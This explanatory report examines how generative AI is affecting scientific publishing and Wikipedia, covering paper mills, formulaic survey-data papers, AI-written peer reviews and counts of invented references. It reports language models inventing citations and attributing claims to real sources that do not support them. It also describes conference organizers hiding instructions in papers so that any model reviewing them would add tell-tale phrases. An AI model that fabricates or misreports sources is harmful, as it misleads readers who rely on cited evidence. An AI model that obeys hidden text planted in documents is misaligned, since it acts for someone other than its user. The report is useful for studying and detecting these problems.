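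It is reasonable to assume that corrections rise in proportion to errors where the people who run into an error can fix it themselves, as on a heavily read encyclopedia page, or where a publisher can run a program over its whole archive. A fixed capacity for correction is more realistic where a few specialists investigate cases by hand, as journals do with suspected fraud. It also fits the large indexes that decide which journals count as legitimate. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) found that Web of Science and Scopus, the two best-known indexes, each remove on the order of a hundred journals a year. About ten times as many journals publish suspected paper-mill products.

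Peer review affects how many unsound papers get in (p) rather than how many are corrected afterwards (c). Its capacity grows somewhat with the number of authors, because some conferences require authors to review. But if AI lets each author submit more papers, the number of papers rises without adding reviewers.

The model treats a corrected paper as harmless, which the omega-3 trial shows is too optimistic.

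### More papers per author

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, estimated how much AI has raised researchers' output. They studied 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law). To build a detector, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the word patterns of the rewrites and the originals. They counted a researcher as an AI user from the first preprint whose abstract looked AI-assisted. These users then posted 36% more preprints on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN than similar researchers who showed no sign of using AI.

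AI may not have caused all of the increase. Researchers choose whether to use it, and the method detects that someone has started only when they post a paper, so the recorded start dates may tend to fall at the beginning of busy periods. On the other hand, the data end in June 2024, and the models have become far more capable since.

Kusumegi and colleagues also tested whether a paper's writing style still gives editors any clue to its quality. They measured writing complexity by sentence length and syllables per word, and used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a rough sign of quality. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no sign of AI use, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR),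 a leading machine learning conference.

An editor with hundreds of manuscripts can't check them all, and good prose used to be a quick but very imperfect way to tell which ones deserved a closer look. If better prose now goes with weaker papers across a large group of submissions, editors need to do more of the time-consuming checking. The result does not establish that AI-assisted papers are worse on average. Reviewers may also have marked some of them down because the prose sounded machine-written rather than because the science was weak.

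### Paper mills

Paper mills stand to gain more than most authors from text that is easy to produce. Richardson and colleagues combined several experts' lists into a collection of 32,786 suspected paper-mill products. The number of these papers had been doubling every 1.5 years, while retractions of all kinds doubled every 3.3 years and the scientific literature as a whole every 15 years. At those rates, paper-mill output grows 16-fold in six years and retractions grow about 3.5-fold. Correction capacity is therefore growing, but too slowly to keep up. Journals had retracted 28.7% of the suspected papers that Richardson and colleagues could match to a publication database, and they project that only about a quarter will be retracted in the long run.

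Journals often don't retract a paper even when the evidence against it is very strong. Researchers mapped 2,213 articles that shared images with one another, which means the experiments can't have happened as described. Journals had retracted only 34% of these articles.

The mills also have help from inside the journals. *PLOS ONE* names the editor who handled each article, so Richardson and colleagues could look for editors who had accepted suspiciously many papers that the journal later retracted or that readers had criticized online. They identified 45, about one in 400 of the journal's editors. These 45 had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30% of its retracted ones, and 25 of them had written retracted papers themselves.

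When an index removes a journal, companies that sell publication can switch to other journals. A company called ARDA advertised guaranteed publication in 14 journals in January 2018 and in 86 by March 2024. The journals on its list published some odd material, including an article about roasting hazelnuts in a journal on HIV/AIDS care. Scopus later removed a third of the Scopus-indexed journals on ARDA's 2020 list, compared with 0.5% of Scopus journals overall. In May 2021, ARDA took a group of removed journals off its website and later replaced them with new ones.

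Most of this happened before ChatGPT. The articles with shared images date mainly from 2015 to 2020, and the growth rates describe a trend that Richardson and colleagues extrapolated from about 2020 onward. They acknowledge that some of the growth may also reflect harder searching. Their figures are therefore weak evidence about AI's effects, but good evidence that journals were already failing to keep up with organized fraud when fake papers still took people time to write. In Mapping Ignorance's *Organized scientific fraud is on the rise*, Richardson argues that a system unprepared for existing fraud is certainly unprepared for generative AI. In *Confronting the inevitable*, a reply to the study, Singer (2025) argues, like Ma, that committing fraud is becoming almost free while peer review remains expensive. Singer adds that the technology can also help detect fraud.

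### Formulaic papers

A dishonest author can now use real data instead of inventing it. The US government interviews, examines and tests about 10,000 people in each two-year round of its National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) and puts the results online. Free software can download the data into a statistics program. The author can then choose one possible cause and one disease, test whether they are associated, and write up the result from a template.

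Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, found 341 formulaic papers. Journals published about four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

A standard significance test gives a false alarm about one time in twenty when there is no real association. The most recent round of NHANES has more than 700 variables, which make about 245,000 pairs. If someone tested every pair and none had a real association, roughly 12,000 would still pass. Researchers who test many associations at once are supposed to apply a stricter threshold, but separate teams that each publish one test have no reason to do so. Suchak and colleagues applied a stricter threshold to a set of 28 papers that each linked a chosen factor to depression, and only 13 of the associations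 were still significant. Some of the other 15 may be real, but the correction could also be too lenient, because nobody knows how many unpublished tests the teams ran.

Authors also chose which years to analyze, often without explaining why. Of 14 papers on one index of inflammation, ten used only part of the available data. Two of them tested whether the index was associated with diabetes, one with data from 2003 to 2018 and the other with data from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had covered diabetes since 1999. Trying different periods until one gives a significant result is a form of p-hacking.

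Suchak and colleagues did not test the papers for AI-written text, so the link to AI rests on timing and on how easily AI could produce such papers. Pressure on researchers in China to publish may explain part of the rise, since only two of the 25 papers from 2014 to 2020 had a lead author there, compared with 292 of the 316 from 2021 to 2024.

Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, found 411 NHANES papers that tested the same association in the same population as another paper. The yearly number rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the number of all NHANES papers only doubled. Within a single year, journals published six papers on the link between chronic kidney disease and the oxidative balance score. The team then had language models rewrite three published papers with slightly altered numbers, which took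 about two hours each. Leading plagiarism software matched no more than 5% of any new manuscript to a single source, too little to cause concern under a publisher's guidance. Three manuscripts are too few to estimate how often the software misses duplicates, but they show that producing one now takes little work.

The pattern extends beyond one survey. *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* describes similar concerns about low-quality genetic studies that use the UK Biobank, a large British collection of health data. Byrne and Stender (2025) write in *More science friction for less science fiction* that similar NHANES manuscripts have reportedly overwhelmed some journals' procedures.

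Survey articles, which summarize the research on a topic, are even easier to produce because they need no new results. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2025) compares AI-generated surveys to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a website with so many requests that real visitors can't get through. Lin and colleagues collected 10,063 computer science papers posted on arXiv from 2020 to 2024 with words such as "survey" or "review" in the title. The number posted each year rose throughout that period, and rose faster from about 2022. They also found more than five reviews of one new technical standard, the Model Context Protocol, posted within about a month.

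Their evidence that AI wrote many of these surveys is weaker. It includes scores from a freely available AI-text detector and a check of ten surveys on one topic, in which pairs shared an average of 60–70% of their references. Ten human experts on a narrow topic might also cite many of the same papers. But redundant surveys are a burden whoever writes them. Students and researchers from other fields depend on surveys to learn what is known, and are the least able to tell good ones from bad. Ma reports that in October 2025, arXiv's computer science section began requiring survey articles to pass peer review before it would post them.

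### Reviews written by AI

Requiring peer review helps only if reviewers can do the work. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. They rose partly because the AI boom has drawn many people into the field, not just because people write faster. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about four each.

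Some of those reviewers had an AI model write their reviews. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, November 2025) reported that Pangram's software classed 15,899 of the conference's reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. Pangram sells AI-text detectors, so it has an interest in a high number, but it also tested the software on reviews from ICLR 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and the software classed none as fully AI-generated.

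That check makes it unlikely that the software mistook many purely human reviews for AI-written ones. It does not show whether the software can distinguish reviews written by AI from those written by a person and polished by AI. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares Pangram's detector with another on the reviews of about 600 papers from the same conference. Pangram's classified 24% of the reviews as fully AI-generated, 32% as refined with AI and 44% as human. The other detector's figures were 5%, 61% and 34%. Both results suggest that AI had a part in most reviews, but they differ almost fivefold on how many it wrote outright, and nobody knows the true number. Whether AI wrote a review or only polished it matters because a polished review can still contain a person's judgment of the paper.

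Emi also found that reviews with more AI text gave higher scores, and took this as a sign that reviewers were letting the model judge the paper. But hurried or lenient reviewers might be more likely to use AI. Kim and colleagues avoided that problem by running a randomized experiment at ICML 2026. They randomly assigned some reviewers to a rule that banned language models and others to a rule that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text, but not for evaluating the work. The two groups' average scores for the same 940 papers differed by 0.002 points on a six-point scale. Kim and colleagues also took the papers whose authors had agreed to either rule and randomly switched a tenth of them to the ban. Conference organizers accepted 27.0% of those papers and 26.5% of the rest.

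This is reassuring about the choice of rule, but less so about AI-written reviews, because many reviewers ignored the ban. Pangram's software classed 48% of reviews as human-written in the group with the ban and 35% in the other group, so the ban changed the classification of only about one review in eight. If those reviews accounted for the whole effect, the results would still be compatible with AI shifting their scores by about half a point in either direction. We also can't tell from scores and decisions whether reviewers caught the errors in a paper.

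In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of the reviewers who had been barred from using language models admitted to using one. The organizers had hidden instructions in the papers that would make a model add two particular phrases to its review, but this flagged only about 1.5% of the reviews covered by the ban. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 reviewers who had broken the rules. ICLR (2025) was more lenient about AI use itself. It held reviewers responsible for whatever they posted and used detectors only to pick out reviews for closer examination.

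Human reviewers often miss errors. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the researchers had planted in a paper. GPT-4, now an old model, could find some such flaws. An AI-written review may therefore catch more errors than the hurried human review it replaces. But if many reviewers use the same few models, they may all miss the same errors, and having several reviews of a paper would then provide less protection than it seems to.

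### Do the extra papers do any harm?

More papers do not necessarily mean more errors. In the model, output could rise by half without increasing the number of unsound papers if their share fell from 2% to 1.33%. That could happen if AI mainly helps honest researchers publish sound work. There is some evidence that it helps researchers who had been at a disadvantage. Kusumegi and colleagues used names and institutions to guess which researchers were native speakers of English. Output rose most for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, by 43% on arXiv and 89% on bioRxiv and SSRN. For researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, it rose by 24% to 46%. Names are a crude guide to first language, but the pattern is what one would expect if AI makes it easier to write in a second language. Some of the extra papers probably report good research that would otherwise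 have appeared later or not at all.

Nobody has measured what share of all scientific papers are unsound. The clearest signs that the share has risen come from narrow areas such as single-factor NHANES studies, where the data are free and the method is a template. Laboratory experiments and long clinical trials still take money and time, so the effort needed to produce a paper has weakened less as a filter there, except against people who only claim to have done the work.

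Readers ignore many papers, but a large number of bad ones can still mislead them. Maupin and colleagues give an example. Three NHANES papers reported that people with low vitamin D in their blood are more likely to be depressed. A more careful analysis of the same survey found that the association disappeared after accounting for diet quality and whether people could afford enough food. The three papers had 30 citations between them in Google Scholar, while the more careful analysis had two. A reader who judged by the number of papers or citations would have come to the wrong conclusion. One example can't show how common this is, and citation counts depend on when a paper appeared.

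Editors and reviewers have to assess a bad manuscript before they can reject it, which leaves them less time for better ones. Researchers who combine all the studies on a question into one estimate are supposed to include every study that meets their criteria, so six near-copies of one analysis can count as six pieces of evidence.

AI may also be bringing more readers to obscure papers. Kusumegi and colleagues compared people who reached arXiv through Bing with those who came through Google, before and after Bing added an AI chatbot in February 2023. Bing users began to open more books and more papers with few citations. Researchers who used AI for writing also cited slightly newer and less-cited work. This helps sound but overlooked research, but it weakens the assumption that bad papers will stay unread.

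Readers who can't check every paper have to decide which ones to skip. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors and reviewers who can no longer judge a paper by its writing may rely more on the author's reputation or university. Little-known researchers would then lose part of what they had gained from AI, because their papers, even sound ones, would be among the first that readers skipped.

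## How many invented references have entered the scientific record?

Several teams have counted invented references, which are easier to count than unsound papers because software can usually check whether a cited work exists by searching library databases. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, checked one conference's papers this way for about four cents a paper. No comparable test exists for failed verification, where the source is real but doesn't contain the claim. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, consider this more common than invented references.

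Some references mix real and invented details. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, found a citation of a real 2023 paper, Self-Refine, that had the correct identification number but invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. Some teams count such a reference as invented and others count it as a mistake, which is one reason their totals differ.

### Counting the excess

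Zhao and colleagues searched for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dated January 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journal articles run by the US National Library of Medicine. For PubMed Central they used a random 10% of the papers. The search had four steps:

1. Software extracted the title of each cited work and looked for it in an index built from two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It found 95.1% of the titles.
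2. A language model removed entries that did not look like academic works, which left 2.33% of references unmatched.
3. The team extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search. That left 1.54%.
4. They looked up the rest in Google Scholar.

Some of the references still unmatched after this cited works that don't exist, some cited real works that no database lists, and in others the software had misread the title. The unmatched share had been fairly stable through late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treated that level as the ordinary error rate and counted only the excess above it as invented, without sorting the references one by one. For example, if 1% of references had gone unmatched before ChatGPT and 1.4% did now, they would estimate that 0.4% were invented.

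| Archive | Invented references as a share of all references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trends continued to December, the four archives received 146,932 invented references in 2025. The method is not precise enough to justify six digits, but Zhao and colleagues expect the true number to be higher because they ignored small differences in spelling and checked only titles. Growth was fastest from mid-2024 and showed no sign of leveling off when the data ended.

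Most of the increase came from papers with only a few unmatched references. In PubMed Central, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 1.43 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.018 points. On SSRN, the share of heavily affected papers rose by more, 2 points, but the share of lightly affected papers still grew much faster. An editor who looks for obviously fake bibliographies would therefore miss most of the problem.

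Less experienced authors cite nonexistent works more often. Zhao and colleagues compared papers that cited invented works with papers from the same field and time, and counted each last author's publications before 2023. Last authors who cited invented works had published 62% less on arXiv and 73% less on SSRN than the comparison group, but only 27% less in PubMed Central. By 2025 their output had caught up. Papers by one author or a small team also had higher rates of invented references than papers by large teams.

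Real researchers named in invented references have, on average, 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those named in comparable real references, and are somewhat more likely to have male names. The real references in the same papers also favor prominent researchers. Language models may therefore be shifting credit toward well-known scientists through references that pass every check and far outnumber the invented ones.

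### Getting past moderators and journals

arXiv's moderators do not check reference lists systematically, but they do turn away manuscripts that look unscholarly. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 rejected manuscripts and estimated that 2.2% of the references in them were invented by August 2025, several times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv got through, because accepted manuscripts are so much more numerous.

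The team checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still in them. Journals may stop more than the other 15%, because a preprint that every journal rejected has no published version and so could not be in the comparison. Joe Shockman, whose company Grounded AI sells reference-checking software, told Naddaf and Quill that the software flags about ten times as many references in submitted manuscripts as in published papers. Shockman has an interest in showing that screening works, but both figures could be right if journals reject many of the worst manuscripts outright and leave the reference lists of the others almost untouched.

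A journal's prestige offers limited protection against invented references. Among PubMed Central journals, the top tenth by scientific impact had markedly fewer of them, and the bottom tenth had markedly more. For the journals in between, rates ranged from 0.11% to 0.24%, with no clear relation to impact.

### The *Lancet* audit

Maxim Topaz, a health data researcher at Columbia University, became interested in invented references after using a chatbot to polish a commentary. Topaz told 林 (2026, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*) that a journal editor found a fake reference in the commentary, even though Topaz knew that chatbots invent them and had checked the list. Topaz and colleagues then audited PubMed Central's open-access papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026 and published the results as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026.

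HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) describes an audit that, unlike Zhao and colleagues' study, tried to identify each fake individually. The audit started with 125.6 million references in 2.47 million papers and kept the 97.1 million that carried a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed assigns to each article it lists. Software compared each reference with the PubMed record for its identifier. If the two disagreed, it searched for the title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and a language model helped to weed out harmless differences such as shortened titles. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that the audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Human reviewers put the system's accuracy at 91%, so a few hundred of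 these may be real works.

News reports often confuse the share of papers in this audit that have at least one fabricated reference with the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* reports the first figure. The second is higher because some papers contain several fabricated references.

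| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 (3.5 per 10,000) | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 (22 per 10,000) | 51.3 by the end of the year |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 (36 per 10,000) | 56.9 |

Topaz reports a rate of 16.7 per 10,000 for review articles, 57% higher than the 10.6 for other papers. These must be rates of affected papers, not references, because 11.4 of every 10,000 papers in the whole audit were affected. Part of the difference probably comes from reviews' longer reference lists, as Topaz acknowledges, since a review with 150 references has more chances to include a fake than an experimental paper with 40. Reviews may therefore be no worse per reference. But doctors who write treatment guidelines rely on reviews, so a fake reference in a review could do more damage.

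In the worst case the team found, a paper on a narrow surgical subject, 18 of the 30 references they could check were fabricated. The fabricated references all fitted the subject and credited real specialists. Two author names recurred on eleven papers in a single surgical journal. Those papers contained 15 fabricated references on topics as far apart as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria, which looks more like a paper mill than careless use of a chatbot. Topaz and colleagues could not establish causes from the audit, and they list paper mills and changes in indexing as possible causes alongside AI. The timing fits AI, because papers written with ChatGPT's help in 2023 would have started to reach the archive in large numbers by 2024.

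Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers when the audit ended. Many of the papers were only months old, and publishers may not have known about the fake references until the audit found them, so the figure may not reflect neglect. A second count a year or two later would be a fairer test of how publishers respond.

### Why the totals are so far apart

Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years. The papers Zhao and colleagues sampled there have about 51 references each. If 0.27% of those are invented, there are about 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers, which is about 27 times the 51.3 per 10,000 in the *Lancet* audit at the end of the same year.

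Much of this gap probably comes from the *Lancet* team's decision to check only references with a PubMed identifier. A reference to a nonexistent work should have no identifier unless a model made one up or software attached the wrong one. The audit therefore left out the references most likely to be invented. It excluded about 28.5 million references, or roughly 760,000 a month. If about 1% of those were invented, they would account for Zhao and colleagues' entire monthly estimate. This calculation shows only that the exclusions could explain the gap.

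As *Practical Neurology* notes, the *Lancet* team also estimated only precision (the share of flagged references that were fabricated), not recall (the share of fabricated references that were flagged). Their total is good evidence that at least several thousand fabricated references exist, but it is not a reliable estimate of how many there are.

Zhao and colleagues' method can overcount, because it would also attribute to invention anything else that made references harder to match after 2022. Authors might, for example, have begun to cite more technical reports or more journals that the databases don't cover. If such changes raised the share of unmatched references by 0.1 percentage points, they would explain more than a third of the PubMed Central figure. The method also counts a real work as invented if a chatbot has reworded its title beyond recognition.

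Two findings suggest that drift is not the main explanation. The unmatched share rose in all four archives, although they cover different subjects and process references differently. Within arXiv, it was higher in subfields and papers whose wording showed more signs of AI. But the correlation across subfields was 0.44, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. Computer science could also account for part of the correlation, because computer scientists use AI heavily and cite a lot of very recent work that databases may not list yet.

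The method can also undercount. It accepts a real title with invented authors, or a nonexistent title if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it. The nonexistent article attributed to Ben Williamson has 43 citations, so it would probably have passed.

Audits can overcount badly, as İlter's first one did. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models led nowhere. After a reader asked how the figures fitted together, İlter checked everything again, using the papers' source files instead of text extracted from PDFs. The corrected version, from November 2026, found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. None of the 939 citations in the original 17% was a fabrication. Most were real works whose identifiers had run into the next word when the software read the PDF, and about 200 were not references but probably scraps of tables and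 captions. The software had also failed to read any references in 16 of the papers, and those papers contained nine of the 13 fabricated references.

Zhao and colleagues' baseline protects them against this kind of error, because software that misreads PDFs does so equally in papers from 2021 and 2025. Still, İlter's 0.14% is well below their 0.39% for arXiv, even though one might expect heavy AI use in the type of paper İlter checked. Fifty papers are too few to settle the matter, especially since two of them contained 11 of the 13 fakes. Those two papers had 336 and 194 references, so only about 2% of each list was fake. Zhao and colleagues' measure would class both as lightly affected, so the clustering İlter found is compatible with the thin spread Zhao and colleagues describe.

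A third count falls between the two large ones. *Nature*'s news team and Grounded AI took a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from five large publishers in 2025, and software ranked them by how suspicious their references looked. Journalists checked the top 100 by hand. They found at least one reference to an apparently nonexistent work in 65, found only genuine references in 22, and could not decide about the other 13. If 65 in 4,000 is typical, more than 110,000 of the roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025 are affected. This extrapolation is rough and may be too low, because the software also flagged a few hundred publications that nobody checked, and smaller publishers may screen less.

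This count, like the *Lancet* audit, rests on individual cases, but its rate of affected publications (1.6%) is about seven times the audit's rate for 2025 (0.22%). It covers all subjects, not just medicine, which may explain some of the difference. It still supports the view that the audit missed most of the invented references, and that Zhao and colleagues are closer to the true scale even if their exact total is too high.

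### Conferences on AI

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, where volunteers review thousands of papers in a few weeks. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, scanned more than 4,000 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest AI conferences. Goldman (2026) reports in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that the company found more than 100 invented citations in at least 53 papers, about 1.1% of those scanned. Each of these papers had passed three or more reviewers. Some of the citations listed "John Smith" and "Jane Doe" as authors.

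Russinovich and colleagues reached a much higher figure for the same conference. They found at least two probably invented references in about one NeurIPS 2025 paper in twenty, and the same rate at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference. Their definition includes real titles with substantially wrong author lists. Their software may also flag too many sound references. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested it on 104 references that they had verified by hand. It caught 32 of the 33 faulty ones but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. Russinovich and colleagues counted only serious mismatches, so their false alarm rate should be lower.

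The machine learning conference ICLR hired GPTZero to screen submissions for its 2026 meeting. The company checked more than 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000 in about 1,000 manuscripts. The organizers rejected the manuscripts in which they confirmed an invented reference, but would not tell *Nature* how many they rejected. At the Association for Computational Linguistics' 2026 conference, ACL, a final check confirmed by human experts found that more than 100 already accepted papers cited nonexistent works.

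Conference papers contained untraceable references even before chatbots. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) checked 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences. Software flagged 2,530 citations, and 16 people spent about a month looking them up and found 739 to be invalid. The share of papers with at least one invalid citation averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and was 1.61% in 2025. An analysis of three other computer science conferences, cited by Naddaf and Quill, found a much steeper rise, from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025. If a team counts more human mistakes as invalid, its baseline is higher, so the same number of AI-invented references produces a smaller relative increase.

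Later counts show the same trend. According to Cursor's *Growing number of phantom citations in scientific articles* (2026), the share of articles by scientists in the Netherlands that cite nonexistent works has increased sevenfold since ChatGPT appeared. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a September study of research on computing education, confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers, all from 2025 or later. At the field's main American conference, the number of invented references rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026. These numbers are small, but the study used a strict manual check, so it is hard to attribute the whole increase to faulty software.

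### What if the sentence is true?

After GPTZero's report, the NeurIPS board replied that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. Its example was an author who gives a language model a partial description of a real work and asks for a formatted reference. This happened with a commentary on the aging brain, which the journal *PNAS* retracted in July 2026. Its authors had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed identifiers into a bibliography. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) reports that most of the dozen or so published references could not be found. The authors presumably had real papers in mind, so their statements may have been well supported, but readers could not find the support. The commentary also broke the journal's rules by including an AI-generated figure.

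In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a sarcastically titled post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2026) rejects the board's argument. Jessica argues that authors cite earlier work to support their claims, so an invented reference is invented evidence, and conferences should treat it as they would invented experimental results, even if the rest of the paper is sound. One reader replied that many citations are a formality, as when health researchers routinely cite a statistic to establish that a disease is bad. The reader suggested judging an invented reference by the kind of statement it supports.

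The reader's distinction seems right about direct harm. An invented reference for something every specialist knows wastes a few minutes and misplaces some credit. But in a review article the references are the evidence, and the ethicists Mohammad Hosseini and David Resnik argue that inventing them there can amount to fabricating data. The distinction works best for specialists, though. A student or a doctor from another field often can't tell whether a sentence is common knowledge, and looks up the source for that reason.

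A single invented reference is probably less dangerous than older kinds of citation error. The five-sentence letter about addiction was real, and anyone who looked it up found a respectable journal and a reassuring number. A proper search usually shows that an invented reference doesn't exist. Another of Jessica's readers preferred fakes because they waste less time than real papers that turn out not to contain the claim.

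Invented references matter mainly as evidence of how the author worked. In an experiment that Naddaf and Quill describe, researchers had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, write six literature reviews, and nearly 20% of the 176 references were fabricated. If authors copied such lists without checking, their papers would contain about four real references, chosen by a model and possibly unread, for every invented one. Some of the real references would not support the sentences that cite them, and none of these audits would detect that. Newer models invent fewer references, so the counts could fall even if authors check no more carefully.

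## What is AI doing to Wikipedia and other volunteer sources?

The journal audits could not show whether a real reference supports the sentence that cites it, but people have checked this on Wikipedia. Its editors, nearly all unpaid volunteers, work under a rule called *verifiability*, which means that a reader who opens the source cited for a claim should find the claim there. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that trains students and academics to edit the encyclopedia, adds in *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) that editors should remove whatever fails this test.

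Anyone can change almost any Wikipedia article, and the change appears at once, so volunteers enforce the rules after publication. They patrol new pages, undo bad edits, put warning banners on doubtful articles and propose the worst ones for deletion. Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* that a small core of very active editors does a disproportionate share of this work, with help from software that undoes vandalism. When that software went offline, damaging edits lasted much longer. Obscure articles have few readers to correct them, so they depend on the patrollers, whose time does not grow with the number of new pages.

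Verifiability also has a gap that is older than AI. In 2008 Dylan Breves, a student in New York, made up the name "Brazilian aardvark" for the coati, a relative of the raccoon, and added it to the animal's Wikipedia article. *The New Yorker* reported in 2014 that British newspapers had since used the name, and that the Wikipedia article had come to cite a newspaper as the source. An editor who adds a *circular citation* like this one is following the rule, because the newspaper does contain the claim.

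Websites that publish AI-written news could make such loops more common. The French technology news outlet Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated. LaLIST's *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that more than 30,000 references and footnotes on Wikipedia lead to 2,187 of them. Some of the cited pages may be accurate, and the count does not show how many took their facts from Wikipedia. But an editor who relies on one of these sites may be using text that nobody checked.

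### How many new articles are AI-written?

The first large estimate came from Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*. They ran two AI-text detectors on recently created pages, each calibrated to wrongly flag 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5. The detectors flagged over 5% of new English articles and smaller shares of German, French and Italian ones. False positives could account for about one of the five percentage points, which leaves roughly 4%, or more if the detectors missed some AI-written articles. The flagged articles were typically lower in quality, and many promoted their subject or took one side of a controversy.

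Later figures are higher. Ellia Lebleu, a doctoral student at the French research institute Inria, helped found WikiProject AI Cleanup, whose volunteers have looked for AI-written text since 2023. Working with the detection company Pangram, Lebleu found that its software flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15% to 16% in early 2026. Lebleu gave these figures to *IEEE Spectrum* in October 2026, according to Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026), an AI-written summary of the interview.

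The 20% figure comes from a different detector and includes drafts, many of which never become articles, so it does not show that the share of AI-written articles quadrupled. Lebleu regards the figure as a minimum because the software flagged no text from before ChatGPT. The fall in early 2026 may have occurred because new rules discouraged people, or because people switched to newer models that Pangram could not yet recognize.

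Volunteers have had to change how they look for AI-written text. In 2023 they could recognize ChatGPT's writing by stock phrases such as "stands as a testament". By 2025 they were looking for structural habits, such as constantly grouping things in threes. No single habit proves that AI wrote a passage, but several together are evidence. Volunteers also look at behavior, since a person can't write five articles of several thousand words in five minutes. In the end they have to open the cited sources. 林, in an October 2026 report for a Taiwanese news site, describes an AI-written passage about the beetle *Estola albosignata* that cited real works in German and French. Both were irrelevant, and the French one was about a different organism.

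In Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), chief technology officer Sage Ross explains that Wikipedia editors used to decide how far to trust a newcomer partly by whether their writing was coherent and showed knowledge of the subject. Someone promoting a company also had to make the effort to learn an encyclopedia's neutral tone. A chatbot can supply both the coherent, knowledgeable writing and the neutral tone, so Wikipedia editors, like journal editors, have lost this clue about whom to trust.

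### Wiki Education's audit

Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, from January 2026, examines the content of AI-written articles in more detail than any other study. The organization brings in about 19% of all new active editors on English Wikipedia, so it had a large set of beginners' work to examine. It ran all 3,078 new articles that its participants had created since 2022 through Pangram's AI-detection software. The software flagged 178 of them, or 5.8%, none from before ChatGPT's release. About half the staff then spent a month checking the flagged articles against their sources.

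The researchers expected to find invented references, but only 7% of the flagged articles, about a dozen, had any. More than two-thirds cited real, relevant sources that did not support the claims attributed to them. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem.

These percentages apply only to the 178 flagged articles. Two-thirds of those is about 120 articles, or 4% of everything the participants had created. Wiki Education reports no matching check of unflagged articles, so the audit can't show how much worse the AI-written ones were. People misreport sources too, but the rate in medical journals before AI was 20%, far lower than nearly every sentence. Ordinary carelessness by students seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

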